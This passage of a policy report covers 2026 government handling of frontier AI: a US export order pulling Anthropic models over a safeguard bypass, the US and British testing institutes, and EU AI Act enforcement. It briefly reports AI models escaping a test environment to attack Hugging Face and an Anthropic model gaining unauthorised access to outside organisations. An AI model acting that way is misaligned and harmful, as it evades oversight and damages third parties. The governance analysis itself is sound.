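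Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objects to how the government acted rather than to its technical judgement. Frazier argues that nobody outside government knew of a rule that Anthropic had broken, that developers could not have planned for one, that the legal authority was doubtful, and that other companies with capable models received no letter. The official's claim about Mythos's capability partly answers the last complaint, but the other three do not depend on whether the bypass was dangerous.

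The order also had drawbacks for security. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and cyber defenders in allied countries also lost access.

Many observers suspected that the order was revenge for an earlier dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge had found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. No public evidence settles the question. A written technical finding from someone outside the dispute would have made the suspicion much easier to test.

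### A power meant for shipments

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to sellers of computer chips, naming specific customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

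Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions in the letter. One is a regulation against helping military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and he did not explain which military intelligence use he had in mind. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the statute requires.

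More basically, it is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when somebody in Paris types a question into Fable, because the model stays on its servers and only the answer travels. For foreigners inside the United States, the regulations apply only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

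The department's best reply is that giving users access to a model is arguably a way of releasing the technology, because they could extract it through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export. The essay does say that the department is probably right about employees who handle the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Overall, it describes the legal basis as "novel and uncertain" but does not call it unlawful.

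Anthropic's formal route was to apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement. In practice it negotiated and sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, though Anthropic itself did not. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's central claim, that the government had gone beyond the export control statute. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm whose lawyers represented it. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department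 could send another such letter with its legality still unresolved.

### Approval by letter

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

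Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for official research.

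Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Licensing authorities give such approval, but the president had disclaimed any new licensing scheme four weeks earlier. Lutnick also had more discretion than ARI's proposed 72-hour limit would have allowed. Under that limit, his order would have lapsed on the Monday evening unless the government had gone to court.

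In the same month, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. OpenAI said that the government's reviews were not sustainable. Reports mention a request but no export order. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request, so complying was not entirely voluntary. A tester that cannot block a release has something close to a veto if another official can punish the developer for ignoring the tester's advice.

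Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño also opposes formal licensing, but argues that a licensing agency created by Congress would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Cases involving two companies in one month are thin evidence of a system, but they show that officials can get much of the effect of licensing without the usual procedure.

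### Was a fact-finder missing, or somebody in charge?

Rasser blames the lack of a trusted process for checking claims like Amazon's. Without one, he argues, private companies decide what the public may use by making unverified statements, which he considers the definition of capture. The Brennan Center instead asks who in the government is responsible for testing and who has the final say.

| Job | Under the order of 2 June | In practice that month |
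|---|---|---|
| Testing | The NSA, Treasury and CISA build a classified test by 1 August | Amazon finds the weakness; CAISI tests the old and new safeguards |
| Standard-setting | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Nobody has defined how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall |
| Licensing | The order authorises no mandatory licence | The Commerce Secretary requires a licence, then approves the models' return |
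| Emergency power | No new power | The Commerce Secretary uses export law |

There is plenty of evidence of confusion. The Commerce Secretary acted although the executive order gave his department only a consultative role. Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, yet he received Amazon's warning and told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Bessent also clashed with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not moved urgently enough. That June, both CAISI and Cairncross held technical meetings in Washington. CISA, one of the three bodies in charge of the new tests, had lost a third of its staff.

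Yet the rivalry did not delay the order, which came about a day after Jassy's warning. It was also clear who had made the decision, since Lutnick signed, relaxed and lifted the restriction. The involvement of too many offices explains why Anthropic had trouble knowing whom to satisfy and on what terms, but not why the government took down two models based on one company's report.

The lack of a fact-finder explains that better, but the government did have testers. CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's own department, had a partnership with Anthropic to test models before release, but nobody was required to consult it. Nothing public shows that anyone in government had reproduced Amazon's result before Lutnick signed. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Lutnick's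 own testers thought highly of safeguards that he had treated as inadequate, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have a weakness worth fixing.

By the night of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and concluded that other models could find the same flaws. Government testers with access to the models could probably have done the same review over the weekend, while the order was in force. They might have found that the problem was confined to Fable, or that a repair would be enough. The emergency order could have taken effect without waiting for such a finding, but the finding would have had to follow within days and reach someone with the power to narrow the order.

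Even a perfect test would not have settled the whole dispute, because Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but denied that it mattered. Deciding how serious a bypass must be before the government recalls a model is standard-setting, and nobody had done it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. This would help officials, but companies whose products officials might recall are writing the scale.

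A separate tester would therefore have helped in June if Lutnick had been required to ask for its findings and a standard had existed to compare them with. Putting one official in charge of everything would have resolved the rivalry but created neither the requirement nor the standard.

### Security officials in the lead

The government has not published the testing framework that was due on 1 August. In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, still found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who receive early access. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres carry out independent assessments while the agencies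 keep the final decision.

A security agency is well placed to do part of this work, because a useful test of attack skills may contain secrets and the NSA knows which weaknesses in American networks matter most. But the NSA also reportedly uses Mythos for its own operations against foreign adversaries, with help from Anthropic's engineers. An agency that wants powerful attack tools for itself has mixed motives when it judges how dangerous they are and who else may have them. The scheme does limit the damage a bad judgement could do, because a designation only leads the government to ask for early access and does not block a release.

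The administration's next steps dealt mainly with coordination. In late September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and announced that they had signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) On 4 October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

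None of the members named in that report comes from the Commerce Department, which has the civilian testers and used the emergency power in June. At least one member has been openly hostile to a company the task force deals with. During the dispute over military contracts, the Pentagon's representative, Emil Michael, publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". The FTC's chairman leads an agency that can sue AI companies. The task force gives the competing offices one coordinator, but that coordinator is no more independent of the president than Lutnick was.

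The NSA, a security agency, is already responsible for setting a standard on cyber capabilities, since its director chooses the threshold that determines which models the government asks to see early. The task force's role is less clear. Trump said it would coordinate federal policy and reach out to AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, but those duties give it no evident power to set a standard or order anyone to meet one.

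Fortune describes the accord as, in effect, a way for the industry to police itself. If the task force began telling companies what good self-policing looks like, officials who answer directly to the president would be setting standards that have no basis in statute.

A company that ignores the voluntary accord breaks a promise but not the law. After the June emergency order, companies may not find that distinction very reassuring.

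## Government testers that cannot stop a release: the US and British institutes

CAISI, which had little influence on the June shutdown, has a larger British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both test frontier models for their governments, often before release, but neither can order a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. They are the closest examples in AI of a tester separate from licensing and enforcement, though they fared very differently in 2026.

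### Two institutes without powers

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for national security threats because such tests need very sensitive knowledge.

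The Biden administration created the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has no role in punishing AI companies. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military and security uses of frontier AI.

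Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the budget ratio at about eight to one. The ratios differ because Transformer includes half of a two-year loan, which brings CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the regular $10 million. By either count, AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

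| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute sets out its responsibilities (mid-2026) | No regulatory powers (mid-2026) |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department; officials also asked to report informally to the White House (November 2026) | The science department until July 2026, then the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years (2026) | About $80–90 million a year, as the two ratios imply (2026) |
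| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's (mid-2026) | Over a hundred technical experts (October 2026) |
| Director | The head of NIST, acting (November 2026) | Henry de Zoete (September 2026) |
| Access to models | Voluntary, under agreements with developers | Voluntary, under agreements with developers |
| Publication | No public reports on models since June 2026 | Evaluations, research reports and open-source test software (2026) |
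| Security agencies | Shares findings inside government; the NSA, Treasury and CISA run the new classified cyber tests (June 2026) | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre; a former official of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025 |

### Why a tester might do better without power

If a government team examining Heron could also fine Larkfield or block the release, the company's lawyers would want to read every log before the engineers handed it over. An engineer who mentioned an odd result in passing might be creating evidence for a prosecution. Testers without those powers can ask naive questions with some hope of candid answers.

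They can also spend their time on testing instead of preparing for hearings, which probably helps an institute recruit people who could earn much more at a developer. And readers have less reason to discount the institute's findings. A regulator who wants Larkfield to make a change is tempted to describe a fault as serious, while the company is tempted to call it trivial, and both end up bargaining over the finding.

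AISI's results are what supporters of this arrangement would hope for. According to CEPA, a think tank, the institute hired people from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped it win companies' trust, and reached agreements to test models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before deployment. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before the release. (The article's author held a Google policy fellowship, and AISI tests Google's models, so its praise for the institute is not quite an outsider's.)

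In April 2026, two months before the US emergency order, Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. Two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), then used the result in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. The law firm Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* quotes the finding they relied on, that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any previous model.

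The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI may still have found some. Anthropic has acknowledged that the US government helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch, and officials who had just stopped CAISI from publishing may not have wanted its findings in a company's document either.

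It is harder to say how much of AISI's success comes from its lack of power. CAISI lacks power too, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and now has an AI start-up, credits early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Developers also benefit from the tests, in which experts attack their products for free, using knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that the companies lack.

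Some American evidence points the other way. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models after the Commerce Secretary had restricted two of them. Fear can evidently lead companies to give access too, although a company that shares out of fear may share only what it has to.

### Which tests a government has to run itself

A tester without regulatory power need not be a public body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) draws on the audit regimes of nine high-risk industries to work out which parts of testing a government should keep. It favors public testing when the product is very dangerous, the information is sensitive, or a company's claims are expensive to verify. It cites nuclear safety and the life sciences as fields whose public bodies need large staffs.

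For AI, they propose that public bodies take part directly in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially those in which testers see some or all of a model's inner workings ("grey-box" and "white-box" tests). Private evaluators under public oversight could handle "black-box" tests, in which the tester only sends requests and reads the answers. These evaluators could also audit companies' governance and security, since such audits are well established in other industries.

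Under this scheme, a private firm could count how many of the twenty practice networks Heron breaks into. A public team would be better suited to examining the version without safeguards, or checking whether Heron's inner workings support Larkfield's claims about it. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this work. CAISI, with less than a third of AISI's staff, almost certainly has far fewer.

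The Associated Press contrasts AI with car safety, where one agency both tests and regulates. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets the national safety standards. Nobody seems to think its crash tests are worthless because it also writes the rules. But it can crash a car without the maker's help, whereas Heron's testers depend on Larkfield. The argument about candour is therefore stronger for AI than for cars, though it would weaken if a law compelled developers to hand over what testers need.

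### What a developer can withhold

No such law gave AISI access in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In the published reply, a government spokesperson did not deny the report but said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October, AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models" after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which did not name the models.

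The mention of the US government matters because most of the companies AISI tests are American, and good relations with them are of limited use if their government forbids them to share their models. Read literally, the June emergency order's licence requirement for foreigners applied to AISI's staff too. The following month, a House of Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to frontier models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026).

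Suppose AISI does get access, and finds that three people can defeat Heron's refusals in nine hours. Larkfield may agree and fix the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If the company thinks the fault is unimportant, AISI can only advise it again and warn ministers. This is Ritchie's main complaint in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie argues that people misread AISI's purpose when they cite it as a reason not to regulate models. The institute exists to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government on them, and it cannot even compel a company to talk to it.

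The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, made a similar criticism in July 2026. It praised AISI's technical capacity but found that AISI depended on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears.

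That would give somebody a reason to act on AISI's findings, but it would also reduce candour. If AISI's reports go straight to a regulator, Larkfield's lawyers will want to read the logs after all. That loss seems worth accepting for serious dangers, because a candid report doesn't protect anyone if the developer disagrees with it and nobody has to act on it. A sensible rule might require the testers to report faults above a certain severity to the regulator and keep the rest between them and the company.

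### CAISI loses its director and its voice

The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over but resigned within months. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

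In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

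The case for withholding results that would help an attacker doesn't apply to everything CAISI published. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had exposed security weaknesses, so that American businesses could avoid unsafe models. Budd welcomed the NSA's expertise and asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, moved towards openness that month, announcing on 18 June that it was releasing parts of its evaluation software.

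CAISI had some of the technical knowledge needed for the shutdown decision, but apparently little say in it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model days before the shutdown, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Politico named seven officials who took part in the discussions, and none were from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the order.

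That makes the argument for moving testers closer to the president a serious one. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to place three senior CAISI officials under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

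On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Supporters of closer ties argue that they could bring CAISI the prominence and perhaps the money it lacks. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry.

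The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because of who would be in charge. Cairncross helped stop CAISI from publishing, so bringing it closer to him is an unlikely way to give it more say. Under an informal arrangement, outsiders also wouldn't know who gave an instruction or whether CAISI could refuse it. A duty to consult CAISI, which was missing in June, would give it influence without changing who manages it.

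### Who investigates the tester?

Testers may miss a danger or leak a developer's secrets, and a test can itself cause an accident. In a company test in 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped from the test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Government testers study the same kinds of agent (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), so they need to plan for the same kind of accident.

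AISI would be a poor choice to investigate an accident in its own laboratory, just as a licensing official is a poor judge of their own earlier approval. It would be tempted to blame the model, while the model's developer would be tempted to blame the laboratory. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has the skills to investigate, but it is also AISI's partner. In October the two were working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, and ministers were considering how companies might report near misses. Any reporting duty should also apply to government laboratories, and their reports should go to someone outside AISI.

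Parliament can question AISI, but has had trouble getting a prompt response. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to AISI's director in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, then offered a date when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence about AI and jobs, so this was hardly a refusal to face an investigation. But if the committee struggles to arrange a meeting, it is unlikely to be able to reconstruct a technical failure.

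The US Congress has had no more success with CAISI. Members began asking in August why CAISI's public reports had stopped, and it was still not publishing them in November.

### Two testers close to power

AISI has also moved closer to the prime minister. An earlier Labour government had planned a bill to make the institute an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Instead, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department in July 2026, and the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

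The same office houses the AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI across the public sector. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung can bring AISI's warnings to the people who set the strategy, access that CAISI lacked in June. But AISI now shares an office with officials whose success depends on people adopting AI, and the argument for separation is strongest where goals conflict in this way.

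AISI's freedom from regulatory work may not last either. When asked about statutory powers for the institute in July 2025, the minister Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. By October 2026 the government was less content with voluntary arrangements. It proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. AISI's staff are the obvious people to run compulsory tests, but companies may cooperate with them now partly because they cannot compel it.

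In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), also promised AISI a "significant role" in shaping technical standards. Advising on standards carries much less power than setting them, but an institute that helps decide what counts as good enough will find it harder to present its test results as plain facts.

For now, AISI can still report unwelcome findings about AI. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the prime minister's office published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believes AI's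 capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them.

The warning suited Burnham, who wants the G20 group of large economies to sign an agreement on AI in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Trump, by contrast, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Because the warning suited Burnham, AISI has yet to face the harder case of giving a prime minister an embarrassing finding.

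Keeping testing separate from regulation probably helped AISI win developers' trust, and it let CAISI's technical work continue through a year of upheaval. But it did not protect either institute from its own government. The White House could remove CAISI's director and suppress its reports while leaving testing and enforcement separate. AISI has had more money and friendlier prime ministers, but nothing on the public record suggests it could refuse a similar order.

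## Laws that combine or divide the jobs: the EU, California and New York

AISI and CAISI can advise developers but cannot give them orders. The European Union has given one office the power to test a model, demand changes to it, take it off the market and fine its developer. California and New York have given their officials much weaker powers, mostly to receive accident reports and seek penalties in court.

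The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as Heron, and another for high-risk systems, which are products for sensitive uses like identifying people from their faces or sorting job applicants. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a "hybrid" arrangement in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, shares enforcement with the member states. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved some of the boundaries with an amending law known as the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

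### One office for general-purpose models

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office does the work but is not a separate agency. The Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission (Springlex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, 2024). The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, is also responsible for Europe's "technological sovereignty", which includes building up its own technology industry. That goal could make the Office too lenient with European developers or too harsh with their American competitors.

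The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills in the details. The Commission judges whether the code is adequate and must publish its assessment. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code formally, on the grounds that a code has little legal effect and that signing it does not create a presumption that a developer complies.

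The Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. Its access rights go far beyond AISI's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Testers can also make Larkfield switch off the logs of their activity, which would keep the company from seeing the tests and training Heron to pass them.

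The EU doesn't license general-purpose models, so Heron needs no approval from Brussels before its release. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can act afterwards by asking the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Oddly, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on recalls has no such condition.

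Since 10 August, the Commission has had a faster route for emergencies. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. It would still have to identify the rule broken, whereas in June nobody outside the US government knew of a rule that Anthropic had broken. But unlike ARI's 72-hour rule, the Commission's regulation sets no date on which the order lapses and doesn't require a judge to confirm it.

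A developer might also argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers did not grant. The regulation is based on two articles of the Act that let the Commission write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and keeping a model off the market is arguably more than a procedure. The Commission could reply that the Act already allows it to restrict or recall a model, and that the regulation only lets it use that power faster.

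### Many bodies for high-risk systems

Suppose a company wants to sell software that identifies people from their faces. Europe's standards organisations write technical standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. If the law requires an outside check, the company hires a "notified body", usually a private assessor. A national authority approves and monitors these assessors, and another authority, responsible for market surveillance, polices the product once it is on sale.

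| Job | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | The company itself or, for some products, an outside assessor |
| Standard-setting | Broad duties in the Act, plus a voluntary code that the Commission assesses | Standards organisations, at the Commission's request |
| Licensing | None | No government licence, but some products need an assessor's certificate |
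| Enforcement | The AI Office | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Emergency power | The Commission | The same bodies that enforce the rules |

Most of the right-hand column is not yet in operation. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late standards and slow national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

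A divided system can start only when its slowest part is ready, and this looks like an example. The comparison with the AI Office is imperfect, though, because the high-risk rules cover far more companies and products, and 27 countries had to set up authorities. A single European agency with the same workload might have been late too.

The omnibus also moved work from the national authorities to the AI Office. If Larkfield builds a tool on Heron for sorting job applicants, the Office now supervises both the tool and the model. If another company builds the same tool on Heron, a national authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises the model. If that tool treats applicants unfairly, each regulator may think the fault lies in the part the other supervises. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how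 the company that built the tool can complain to the Commission about Larkfield. A national authority can ask the Office to investigate a system the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

Another change brings back the problem of officials judging their own approvals. If a system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Office is now responsible for that assessment and also receives the incident reports and investigates if the system later fails. Lawmakers reduced the conflict by requiring the Commission to delegate the assessment to a notified body. But the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, so a faulty certificate would still embarrass the Commission. The overlap should be small for now, because notified bodies currently have a role for only one type of system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, biometric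 systems.

### Who can contradict the AI Office?

A scientific panel of independent experts may send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, under rules reproduced by Springlex (2025). The Commission "may" then use its powers after informing a board of member states' representatives. An alert is therefore advisory, though an official who ignored one would find that decision hard to justify after an accident.

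The Commission can also hire panel members to evaluate a model, without a further selection process. That saves time, but an expert who voted for an alert could then test whether the alert was justified. The Commission could avoid this by choosing members who had not voted for the alert.

When choosing any outside evaluator, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an evaluator, so the rule is looser than the ban on auditing former clients that participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop wanted. Larkfield can object to the Commission's choice.

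The Act has stricter rules for private assessors of high-risk systems. An assessor must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, and it cannot do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. At the national authorities that approve assessors, the officials who decide on an application cannot be the ones who examined it. The company still pays its assessor, even when the assessor is working for the Commission.

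Courts provide the strongest check, but mostly after a decision has been made. Before fining Larkfield over Heron, the Commission has to send the company preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give it access to the evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. National judges have less power. If the Office needs a judge's permission to search a company's premises over a high-risk system, the judge can refuse a search that is arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the investigation is necessary.

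None of these checks makes the Office independent of the Commission. The European Parliament and Council promised it "adequate resources" for enforcement, but did not specify an amount and left the funding to the ordinary budget.

### The first four months

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 developers received them. Some requests concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. In September the Commission said through a spokesman that it could recall models "in extreme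 cases", according to AFP, cited in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

In the hardest cases so far, both from that summer, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the Office sent formal requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In the Office's place, AISI could only have asked the companies again. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all, so the Office's powers may not extend to accidents in a developer's own laboratory.

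It is also unclear how quickly the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the blog post, or if the Commission received it and did not tell Parliament.

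No public report up to early December mentions a fine, a recall or a compulsory evaluation under these powers. Four months of letters is too little evidence to judge whether combining the jobs works. The first contested recall will be far more informative, because it will show whether the Office's own testers can persuade the Commission to act or hold back.

### California and New York

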